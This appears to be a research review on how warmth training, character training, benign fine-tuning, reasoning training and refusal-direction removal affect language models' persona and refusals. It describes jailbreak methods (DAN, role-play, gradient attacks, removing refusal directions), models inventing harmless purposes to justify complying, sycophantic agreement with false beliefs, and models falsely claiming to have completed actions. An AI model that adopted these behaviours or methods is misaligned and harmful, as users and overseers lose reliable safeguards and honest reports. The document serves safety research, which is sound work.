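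Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer to questions about facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine by an average of 7.43 percentage points. When users stated a false belief with their question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', often because they agreed with the user. The gap was also larger when users said they were sad. The training made the models more sycophantic even though nobody had trained them to agree with false beliefs.

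Fine-tuning the models to be warmer affected their honesty, but they still refused AdvBench's harmful requests about as often as the original models did. Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate, which suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the warm models' errors.

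This result makes it more puzzling that Su and colleagues' sycophantic models were vulnerable. Those models had more extreme training, with answers that praised the user lavishly and agreed even when the user was wrong. The warmth data kept the content of the original replies, so any refusals in it would have remained refusals in a kinder tone. This could have helped the warm models learn to be warm without giving users everything they ask for.

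Another difference is that Su and colleagues used prompts that matched the sycophantic character, while Ibrahim and colleagues tested refusal with plain harmful requests. The sycophantic models might also have refused most plain requests, and the warm models might have complied with a prompt that appealed to their kindness. The warmth experiment therefore shows that a persona shift does not always make a model more likely to comply with plain harmful requests, but it leaves open whether the shift makes the model easier to jailbreak.

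### When "robust" refers to the character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) also found that models could take on new characters without losing all their refusals. Their project produced the sarcastic and poetic models that declined to say where to buy steroids. They trained 11 personas into each of three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The personas ranged from humorous and loving characters to a "misaligned" assistant that hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner.

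The training starts with about ten first-person statements describing the character. A larger model answers prompts while following these statements, and the smaller model learns to prefer those answers to its original ones. The smaller model then writes 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trains on them. This is meant to teach the model to treat the character as its normal self rather than a role.

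Maiya and colleagues report that the trained characters are more robust to adversarial prompts than characters created with system prompts or steering. They measured whether the models stayed in character, not whether they resisted jailbreaks. They gave the models 500 ordinary prompts, each with one of eight instructions to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. A separate classifier then predicted the persona from each answer. An attack succeeded if the model went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant.

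In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, and the character-trained model had to continue when the user asked for more. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona perfectly, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. For models trained without the self-written reflections and conversations, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, so this additional training helped the models keep their new character even after an answer in the old one.

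A model could score perfectly on both of Maiya and colleagues' tests and still answer every harmful request, because the tests measure whether an attacker can make it abandon its new character, whereas a jailbreak is meant to make it abandon its refusals. If the new character is malicious, a prompt that restores the ordinary assistant may also restore its refusals. Making that character more robust could therefore make the model harder to return to safe behaviour.

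If the character is caring or ethical, the same robustness might help the model resist role-play jailbreaks that try to replace it with a less scrupulous one. A classifier that recognises the character cannot test this, because a model can keep a caring tone while explaining how to do something dangerous.

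## Does ordinary fine-tuning change persona and jailbreak resistance together?

Most people fine-tune a model to do a job, such as drafting contracts or solving mathematics problems, and their training data don't describe a persona. If the data also contain nothing harmful, this is called benign fine-tuning. It is a useful way to test whether moving away from the assistant persona is what makes a model easier to jailbreak. If it is, benign fine-tuning should weaken a model's resistance mainly when it also changes the model's persona. Many researchers have measured refusals after benign fine-tuning, but few have measured persona in the same models.

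### Harmless data and lost refusals

In the study that gave models an obedient identity, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary data. They used one pass through Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images. The table shows how often the models gave the most harmful kind of answer to the study's harmful instructions.

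| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The requests contained no attack, so these are direct compliance rates. Each model had the same system prompt before and after training, so the prompt can't have caused the change. Refusals weakened unevenly. With every dataset, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety training may have covered some subjects better than others. That would explain the pattern without any change of persona.

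He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, investigated which harmless examples do the damage. Their main method uses gradients, which show how training would adjust the weights to make an answer more probable. If the model takes one training step on example z with learning rate η, its loss on another example z′ changes by about

−η ∇ℓ(z)·∇ℓ(z′).

When the two gradients point the same way, learning z also makes the answer in z′ more probable. He and colleagues therefore gave each harmless example the score

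g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe,

where g(z) is the example's gradient, g_harm is the average gradient for ten harmful answers, and g_safe is the average for safe replies to harmful requests. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually settle whether it is a refusal.

Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 66.5% of AdvBench's harmful requests after training on the 100 Alpaca examples with the highest scores, compared with 13.0% after 100 random examples and 3.8% after the 100 with the lowest scores. A second method, which chose examples whose activations resembled those of harmful answers, raised compliance to 71.0%. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to only 65.8%.

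The most damaging examples were mostly lists, bullet points and mathematics. Instructions for a crime are often written as a numbered list, so training on harmless lists may make the model more likely to begin such an answer. This would weaken refusals even if the model's apparent values stayed the same.

### Which data, and how much training?

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the fine-tuning datasets contained general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), and two contained narrow tasks (GSM8K's school mathematics problems and MedQA's medical exam questions).

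In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with plain harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca had this effect in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The two task datasets changed compliance by only a few points, except for GSM8K in OLMo-2-13B, which raised it by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning raised compliance more than LoRA did. Llama 3.1 8B went from complying with 0.7% of harmful requests to 53.5 to 84.4% after full fine-tuning.

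Other studies report different results for mathematics data. In tests on Llama 2 by He and colleagues, random mathematics examples damaged safety more than random general instructions did. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K. But in Cao and colleagues' tests, the same model complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on either task dataset.

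Differences in training settings may explain some of this. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate before levelling off, and suggests a lower rate as a simple precaution. The random seed also matters. When Cao and colleagues repeated a LoRA run with a different seed, compliance typically changed by about 5 points, and once by 26.

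Choosing fine-tuning data carefully reduces the damage to refusals but may not prevent it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) compared fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples with fine-tuning on 100 whose gradients conflicted least with the model's safety training. In one setting, the model answered 83.0% of harmful requests after training on the random examples and 54.2% after training on the selected ones. Even data that conflict little with safety training can therefore disrupt refusals, perhaps because any sizeable change to the weights does so.

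### Weakened models still register harm

A model might refuse less because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because the distinction no longer leads to a refusal. Cao and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple formulas that use a model's activations to classify a request as harmful or harmless. They fitted the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They measured the separation between the two kinds of request as

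d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of the scores,

then divided the fine-tuned model's d′ by the original's. A result of 1 means that the probe separates the requests as well as before.

At the last token of the request, this ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But just before the answer begins, the median ratio was 0.87 in models that kept their refusals and 0.38 in those that lost them. Across all 138 models, the ratio just before the answer tended to be smaller in models whose compliance had risen more (a rank correlation of −0.87).

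One of their examples is a request for instructions on robbing a bank. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, the request's position just before Llama's answer was originally 1.02. After training on GSM8K, it was 1.01, and the model still refused. After training on Alpaca, it was 0.52, and the model began writing a plan for the robbery.

The probes worked less well on requests from other sources, where the models that lost refusals kept a median of 84% of the original separation at the end of the request. The probes also can't show whether the model uses the information they detect in its activations.

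Chowdhury and colleagues found much the same pattern under successful role play, so benign fine-tuning and role play may weaken the same step. This doesn't show that benign fine-tuning gives the model a new character, because Cao and colleagues tested neither persona nor jailbreaks.

### Six datasets and three attacks

Pandey and colleagues measured how the same models responded to attacks and plain requests, along with what they call persona shifts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on six datasets. One was Alpaca, three covered electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity, and two (LAT-Harmful and CB-Harmful) paired harmful requests with compliant answers.

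They attacked each model with GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ, which all use the model's gradients to search for text that draws out harmful answers. None of these attacks involves giving the model a character to play. The table shows the average attack success rate, the direct compliance rate on HarmBench, and the scores on two of the persona tests, TruthfulQA and EQ-Bench (which measures emotional intelligence).

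| Training data | Attack success | Direct compliance | TruthfulQA | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 17.0% | 54.1 | 62.8 |
| Alpaca | 20.4% | 17.5% | 53.7 | 60.5 |
| Engineering | 20.0% | 17.0% | 54.0 | 61.5 |
| Law | 21.7% | 17.5% | 54.0 | 61.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | 17.8% | 53.8 | 62.1 |
| LAT-Harmful | 42.5% | 57.0% | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| CB-Harmful | 61.7% | 62.3% | 46.9 | 56.5 |

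Training on harmless data makes models only very slightly more vulnerable to jailbreaks. This is weak evidence for Pandey and colleagues' conclusion that specialist data can make a model more vulnerable by accident while its persona stays largely stable. If they were right, ordinary fine-tuning would weaken jailbreak resistance without a persona shift, which would count against the persona explanation.

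The success rates for individual categories of request imply that each attack was tested on only 80 requests. GCG succeeded on 11 of them against the original model and on 15 against each of the law and cybersecurity models. The largest rise after specialist training, 5.0 percentage points, therefore represents only four requests. If only those four results changed, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. Three of the law model's four extra successes were in the copyright category, which consists mostly of requests for song lyrics and passages from novels.

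The harmful datasets had a much larger effect, and similar results for PEZ on Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon 7B make this finding more convincing. However, most of the effect was direct compliance, meaning that the models answered requests without any attack. The model trained on LAT-Harmful answered 57.0% of plain requests and 42.5% of those with an attack. The comparison is rough, because the plain test used 400 requests and the attacks only 80, but there is no sign that the attacks overturned many refusals. In this respect the models resemble Model B in the earlier example.

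### Why did so little change?

Fine-tuning on Alpaca barely affected Llama 3.1 8B in Pandey and colleagues' study. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the model's compliance from 0.7% to at least 34%. Both teams used rank-16 LoRA adapters, but Pandey and colleagues used a learning rate a quarter as high and stopped training once the loss fell to 1.3.

Their measurements of the models' activations also suggest light training. Every 50 steps, they calculated

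drift = 1 − cos(h_t, h_{t−50}),

where h_t is the model's activation at step t. This is zero if the activation still points in the same direction. For the three specialist datasets, the drift never exceeded 0.00024 in any interval, equivalent to a turn of just over one degree. For CB-Harmful it reached 0.0116, or about nine degrees. The specialist models may have kept both their persona and their resistance simply because the training hardly changed them.

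The persona tests cover only a few aspects of character, so they could also have missed a change. They can detect some changes, since the models trained on harmful data scored about 7 points lower on TruthfulQA. This drop weakly supports the idea that persona and refusals change together, though the harmful data could easily have changed both directly.

### Can the analysis show what caused the vulnerability?

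To find what might explain the differences, Pandey and colleagues correlated 13 features of the datasets with the attack success rate, including the length, toxicity and variety of vocabulary of the prompts and answers. Success rates tended to be higher with longer answers (a correlation of 0.714) and more toxic prompts (0.708), with reported p-values around 0.001.

Those p-values fit a sample of 18, which is probably the six datasets counted once for each of the three attacks. But each dataset has the same average answer length for all three attacks, so there are only six independent length values. With six data points, the same correlation of 0.714 has a p-value of about 0.11. The two harmful datasets also have long answers, averaging 123 and 374 tokens, compared with 45 to 65 for Alpaca, engineering and law. Length may therefore predict vulnerability here only because it is correlated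 with harmful content.

Pandey and colleagues then used causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of one variable on another into two parts. The indirect effect passes through a third variable, the mediator, and the direct effect is the rest:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect.

Their mediation analysis estimates how much a feature of the dataset affects an attack's success rate, both directly and through drift in the model's activations. They measure the success rate on copies of the model saved during training. For toxic prompts, they estimate a total effect of 0.88, of which 0.82 is indirect (through the drift) and 0.06 is direct. Taken at face value, this means toxic prompts make a model vulnerable mostly by changing its activations.

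This would not show that a persona shift made the model vulnerable, because learning some law or a new writing style would also cause drift. The analysis also assumes that nothing else affects both drift and attack success rate. Compliant answers to harmful requests could plausibly affect both, and only the two harmful datasets contain them.

The outcome is also a poor measure of resistance. For this analysis, Pandey and colleagues used an attack that adjusts the numbers representing the input, which gives it far more freedom than an attack made of words. It succeeded 62.5% of the time before any fine-tuning. After 500 steps, it succeeded 70.0% of the time against both the cybersecurity and the LAT-Harmful models, although the LAT-Harmful model complied far more often with plain requests. They also report a direct effect of 0.84 for toxic answers, but its p-value is 0.588, so the data provide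 no real evidence for it.

### Six ways to train on the same task

Another way to separate persona from resistance is to keep the task fixed and change the training objective, the formula that training minimises. *Objective Matters* compared six objectives on GSM8K, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity. Most of its detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on 25,000 to 800,000 tokens.

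Supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary method, makes the answers in the training data more probable. Conditional fine-tuning does the same but puts a tag such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt, so that users can later request the safe behaviour.

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave, such as a request for faulty logic, to some of the training prompts (half of them in this study). If the training answers contain that fault, the model can learn to produce it only when told to. The fault should then be rarer without the instruction.

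Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ for each prompt x. The study gives its loss as

L_DPO = −log σ(βΔ), with Δ = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. If β is 1 and both answers are equally probable, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes four times as probable as the other, the loss falls to 0.22. Training can achieve this by making the rejected answer rarer, without making the preferred answer any more probable.

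Odds ratio preference optimisation, or ORPO, combines this kind of comparison with ordinary fine-tuning:

L_ORPO = L_SFT − λ log σ(Δ).

The first term keeps the preferred answer probable, and the second separates it from the rejected one.

KL regularisation penalises the model for moving away from the original model's predictions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. The study gives the loss as L_task − λD_KL, which would reward the model for moving away. The sign should be plus, and the minus is probably a misprint, since the text describes a penalty.

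### Jailbreak results that conflict

The researchers attacked the models with five fixed prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The prompts used a promise to help at the start of the answer, the DAN character, a role as an unrestricted assistant, a request for a Wikipedia article, and translation into Zulu. With up to 50,000 tokens of training, the training objectives gave similar results. With more training, they report that vulnerability rose fastest under supervised fine-tuning and DPO, more slowly under inoculation prompting and KL regularisation, and least under ORPO.

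*Objective Matters* also reports averages over all attacks and training budgets, and these support a different conclusion. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B with 95% confidence intervals.

| | GSM8K | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5 ± 1.2% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | 12.3 ± 1.9% | 12.4 ± 1.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4% | 12.4 ± 1.8% | 11.8 ± 1.7% | 11.2 ± 1.7% |
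| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3% | 10.9 ± 1.7% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | 11.6 ± 1.7% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4% | 10.8 ± 1.7% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | 11.8 ± 1.8% |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0% | 11.5 ± 1.7% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | 11.5 ± 1.7% |
| KL regularisation | 11.5 ± 1.6% | 11.0 ± 1.7% | 12.0 ± 1.8% | 11.7 ± 1.7% |

According to the text, supervised fine-tuning and DPO were consistently more vulnerable, particularly on tasks like GSM8K. But on GSM8K, supervised fine-tuning has a lower average than inoculation prompting, and its confidence interval lies entirely below that of KL regularisation. On the other three tasks, all the intervals overlap.

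The averages include small training budgets, so they and the text could both be right if the jailbreak rate under supervised fine-tuning started unusually low and rose steeply. The main graph of vulnerability against training covers only the DAN attack. Even if the averages and the text are both right, the claim that inoculation prompting protects a model depends on results at the largest budgets, and perhaps on some attacks more than others.

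ORPO's advantage is clearer on GSM8K, but it came with lower accuracy in mathematics. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems, compared with 9.3% and 73.5% for inoculation prompting. Pandey and colleagues measured 75.7% on GSM8K for the same Llama model before any fine-tuning. The two teams may have tested it differently, but ORPO's better resistance to jailbreaks could partly reflect a less capable model.

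The researchers included unsafe answers among the rejected examples for ORPO and DPO, which trained these models directly against unsafe behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning had no such examples, so the comparison changed both the data and the training objective. The unsafe examples alone cannot explain ORPO's success, because DPO had them too and did worse. Still, supervised fine-tuning with some added refusals would have been a fairer comparison.

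### Persona drift under each objective

*Objective Matters* measured persona with P(match), the probability of answers that fit a trait, averaged over Anthropic's questions on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Most changes from the original model were too small to detect until the budget reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning then caused the largest rise in P(match) on GSM8K. DPO also caused a clear rise, and inoculation prompting closely followed supervised fine-tuning. The paper found no statistically significant shift with ORPO or KL regularisation at any budget.

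Training on correct answers to school mathematics problems seems unlikely to make a model more Machiavellian. The rise may be a real persona shift, or long training on GSM8K may only have changed how the model begins its answers, which can also change P(match). A penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's might hold P(match) steady by preserving those openings. Judge-scored answers to open questions would have helped distinguish a persona shift from a change in how answers begin.

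Scores for toxicity, truthfulness, gender bias and emotional intelligence stayed mostly stable in the same models. These are largely the tests that Pandey and colleagues used to measure persona shifts, so their flat results do not rule out a change in Dark Triad traits. It's also possible that the Dark Triad questions detected a change in answering style that the other tests missed.

The inoculation prompting results give the best evidence on the link between persona shifts and jailbreaks. If the reported advantage at large budgets is real, models trained this way resisted attacks better than ordinary fine-tuned models, even though their persona scores shifted just as much. Jailbreak resistance would then depend on something other than the traits these persona questions measure.

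GSM8K's answers to mathematics problems are correct, so they contain little misbehaviour to inoculate against. Because the method as described changes only the prompts, the model would have practised answering correctly after being told to misbehave. This could teach it to disregard such instructions, which would help it resist jailbreaks without affecting how it answers questions about its character.

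On GSM8K, KL regularisation showed the opposite pattern, with stable persona scores but the highest average attack success rate of the six objectives. Only ORPO kept both persona scores and attack success low, and its training data included unsafe examples. Across these objectives, a stable persona score did not reliably go with better jailbreak resistance. However, each pattern comes mainly from one model and one dataset, and the averages are not adjusted for how often the models answered the same requests without an attack.

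### Models that argue themselves into compliance

Training on mathematics can have a much larger effect when it teaches a model to reason at length before answering. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, whose developers had trained them on subjects such as mathematics, science and code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's questions. Afterwards, they did so for 60 to 95%. Yong and Bach call this an attack success rate, but it measures direct compliance, since the prompts contained no attack. The rates also include fairly mild answers, because the threshold was 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

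In many cases, the model assumed a harmless purpose for the request and then complied. Asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote that this was a serious crime, but then that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request supported this. Other models treated the question as hypothetical or assumed that the user was writing a story. Such reasoning appeared in 20 to 60% of the harmful answers, so it explains only some of the lost refusals.

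The training data did not obviously teach these excuses. Yong and Bach found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user", in the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1, one of the model families. The models could still recognise harm, since the three reasoning models they asked to classify the same questions called 95 to 99% of them unsafe. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) likewise attributes such failures mainly to the reasoning that follows once a model has recognised harm.

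Yong and Bach say the models develop a "more compliant persona". They found a direction for compliance using the method for finding persona vectors, contrasting answers given under instructions to help with those given under instructions to refuse. The questions came from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 was much further along this direction than the Qwen model it was fine-tuned from.

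This direction mainly separates answering from refusing, so it measures willingness to comply. It doesn't show that the model became less honest, less kind or otherwise different in conversations where refusal isn't an issue. A model with the same helpful character as before could produce these results if, when in doubt, its reasoning assumed that users had good intentions.

They did show that the excuses themselves affect compliance. When a judge model identified a self-jailbreaking sentence, they had s1.1 rewrite it until it no longer contained an excuse, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. Across 102 cases, the original sentences raised the model's compliance score by an average of 3.1 and lowered its perceived-harmfulness score by 2.9. The replacements changed compliance by −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by 0.1. Strengthening the perceived-harmfulness direction after an excuse also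 restored many refusals.

The excuses closely resemble the fictional scenarios and claims of good intent that people write into jailbreaks, and Yong and Bach found that these excuses could jailbreak other models. Reasoning training can therefore lead a model to write part of an attack itself. A test that assumes plain requests involve no adversarial text would miss this, because the model adds that text after it receives the request.

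Adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to s1.1's training data restored refusals to over 95% on safety benchmarks without reducing the model's reasoning ability. The reasoning before about 37% of the safe answers still contained excuses. The model's compliance score had fallen, and it could now consider an innocent explanation for a harmful request and still refuse.

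## Can refusals and persona change separately?

If refusing is part of the assistant character, removing a model's refusals should change its character in other ways, and giving it a malicious character should make it refuse less. If refusal and character are separate, researchers should be able to change one without the other, and several experiments seem to have done so. The simplest method uses a direction in the model's activations to remove its refusals, without training it on harmful answers.

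### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model harmful and harmless requests and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = h_harmful − h_harmless.

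Researchers calculate persona vectors in much the same way, but from answers that do and do not show a trait.

Arditi and colleagues removed the direction by subtracting the part of each activation that lay along r. If later layers depend on this signal to start a refusal, they no longer receive it, and the model answers as it would answer a harmless request. On HarmBench, the share of harmful requests that Qwen 7B answered rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama 2 7B, the share rose from 0% to 22.6% with its standard system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and reached 79.9% without that prompt. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the poses might strain the body.

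Pretrained models already have the refusal direction. It is strongly active on harmful requests and weakly active on harmless ones, even though these models have not yet learned to refuse. Safety training therefore seems to connect refusal to a distinction the model learned in pretraining. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

At least one jailbreak appears to work by suppressing the refusal direction. In Qwen 1.8B, a nearly nonsensical string found by automated search lowered the refusal signal on harmful requests to about the level of harmless ones, while random strings of the same length did not. Because the string describes no character, this result fits Marks and colleagues' doubt about whether such attacks change who the Assistant is. However, the analysis covers only one string and one small model.

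Arditi and colleagues checked only briefly whether removing the refusal direction changed a model's character. Llama 3 8B's answers to a few harmless requests barely changed. When asked which of five requests it would accept, it still said it would reject a request for Molotov cocktail instructions, although its reason no longer made sense. The model described itself much as it had before, even though it had stopped refusing requests. With only a handful of examples and no trait scores, the check could easily have missed a moderate persona shift.

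### Refusal may need several directions

Later research suggests that more than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "cones" in the activation space of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions, and any direction inside it can control refusal. Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions.

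*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, with safety and content-policy refusals closer to each other than to the rest, but steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core set of features that all refusals share, while other features shape the style of each kind. How a model refuses could therefore be part of its persona even if the decision to refuse is not.

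Recognising harm also seems distinct from refusing. *HARC* (2026) calculates separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and finds that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt could therefore suppress the refusal signal without suppressing the harmfulness signal, as Chowdhury and colleagues observed in successful role-play jailbreaks.

These results limit what an experiment that removes one refusal direction can show. Even if the model keeps its persona, that persona may still be connected to the parts of refusal that remain.

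### Three ways to remove refusals

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compares three ways of removing refusals from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewards answers violating a safety policy, and removal of the refusal direction from the weights. The two training methods used the same 64 harmful requests, but only supervised fine-tuning gave the model answers to copy.

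All three methods brought harmfulness scores close to the maximum of 5 when a judge model rated answers to plain requests from AdvBench and another benchmark. The methods differed more in a second test, which pooled two collections of harmful requests. The table shows how often the models complied in that test, how many GSM8K mathematics problems they solved, and how often they treated nonexistent things mentioned in a question as real.

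| | Harmful compliance | Mathematics | Accepted nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 23.6% | 83.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, supervised | 67.3% | 74.6% | 96.8% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 83.7% | 98.8% |
| Qwen, direction removed | 68.7% | 84.7% | 75.5% |
| Llama, original | 23.3% | 76.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama, supervised | 46.0% | 2.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 80.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |
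| Llama, direction removed | 77.6% | 77.0% | 12.5% |

Removing the direction from Llama comes closest to eliminating refusals without changing anything else. The model complied with most harmful requests but was about as good at mathematics as before, and no more likely to accept that something nonexistent was real. Supervised fine-tuning did far more damage. Llama could no longer solve even simple mathematics problems, and its harmful answers were less often usable.

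### Which traits changed?

Kabir and Tiganj also gave the models the PERSIST questionnaires. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the scores most in both model families. Reinforcement learning and removing the refusal direction had smaller effects that depended on the family. After reinforcement learning, Qwen's Big Five scores stayed close to the original model's, but its Dark Triad scores moved further. Llama's Dark Triad scores shifted more noticeably after reinforcement learning, while removing the refusal direction left its Big Five scores closer to the original model's.

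Harmful compliance can therefore rise sharply with only a modest change in questionnaire scores. But reinforcement learning did change the persona, since it shifted the Dark Triad traits, which are the most relevant to a malicious character. Each result comes from one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

The large shift after supervised fine-tuning is hard to interpret as a new character, because a model that has lost most of its mathematical ability may also answer questionnaires badly. Harmful training can also change how a model uses a rating scale. Costa and Vicente gave GPT-4o the Big Five Inventory while it played 100 characters. Training on insecure code raised the share of answers at either end of the scale from 29.8% to 60.4%. The model still made no mistakes in a simple lookup task with the same answer format, so it had not merely stopped following instructions.

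Besides having a different objective, supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate 100 times higher than reinforcement learning. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that this may explain part of the extra damage. The comparison shows that models can reach similar harmfulness with very different side effects, but it does not show that supervised fine-tuning always has worse ones.

### Complying while recognising harm

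Kabir and Tiganj next asked the models to assess harmful requests instead of answering them. The models rated how far each request violated a safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance a helpful answer would contain. After reinforcement learning, both models gave about the same ratings as the originals, although they complied with such requests when asked plainly. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratings collapsed. Removing the refusal direction had a moderate effect on Qwen's ratings and almost none on Llama's.

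A reminder to consider safety before answering restored many refusals. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, it cut the average harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 (the lowest possible) for Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 for Llama. The score for the supervised version of Qwen fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reinforcement learning leaves a model responsive to such reminders and supervised fine-tuning does not, but their Llama results contradict this, because the supervised version's score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly more than the reinforcement-learning version's.

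The reminder may have worked because training had left the assistant's values intact and only taught the model a habit of complying. But the prompt also included the question of whether a safe assistant should refuse, which hints at the desired answer, so a model that had learned to do whatever the user seemed to want might also have refused. Testing an equally long reminder unrelated to safety would have shown whether added text alone had the same effect, but it would not have separated these two explanations.

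Reinforcement learning did change one behaviour that people would probably count as part of character. The models became so compliant that they claimed to have completed actions they had no means of performing and invented facts about nonexistent things. Kabir and Tiganj then trained them for 50 more steps, rewarding them for admitting when they could not do something. Llama's rate of accepting nonexistent things as real fell from 97.0% to 2.0%, while its harmful compliance fell only from 80.7% to 75.6%. Qwen's rate fell less, from 98.8% to 78.8%, and its harmful compliance also stayed about the same. Training could therefore correct much of this false helpfulness without restoring refusals.

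Putting the original model's refusal direction back restored many refusals in the models from which Kabir and Tiganj had removed it, some in those trained by reinforcement learning, and essentially none in those trained on harmful answers. This is another sign that the methods worked differently, so a single repair is unlikely to work on every model that has stopped refusing.

### Misaligned models that still refuse

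The experiments described so far removed refusals and looked for a change in persona. Betley and colleagues also studied the reverse case by comparing their insecure-code models with versions of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models were far more likely to refuse harmful requests, yet they gave many more misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The models trained to comply rarely expressed malicious views. Misalignment and jailbreaking are therefore distinct changes, even in models that both started from GPT-4o.

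Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which never learned to refuse, was not broadly misaligned until they trained it on bad advice. This supports half of the contrast, that a model can lack refusals without being broadly misaligned.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the same separation in models' weights. They identified weights that helped a model write harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Removing as little as 0.0005% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. The model could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous.

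Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights a model needs to help with harmful requests did not prevent emergent misalignment during later fine-tuning. They then removed a different set of weights and trained the model on bad medical, sports or financial advice. The model still learned to give the bad advice but showed less misalignment on other subjects. The ability to help with harmful requests and the tendency to become broadly misaligned therefore depend on at least partly different weights. This shows that the weights are necessary for the behaviour, not that they contain a whole persona. Removing the first set also made models refuse more harmless questions, so its effects were not limited to harmful answers.

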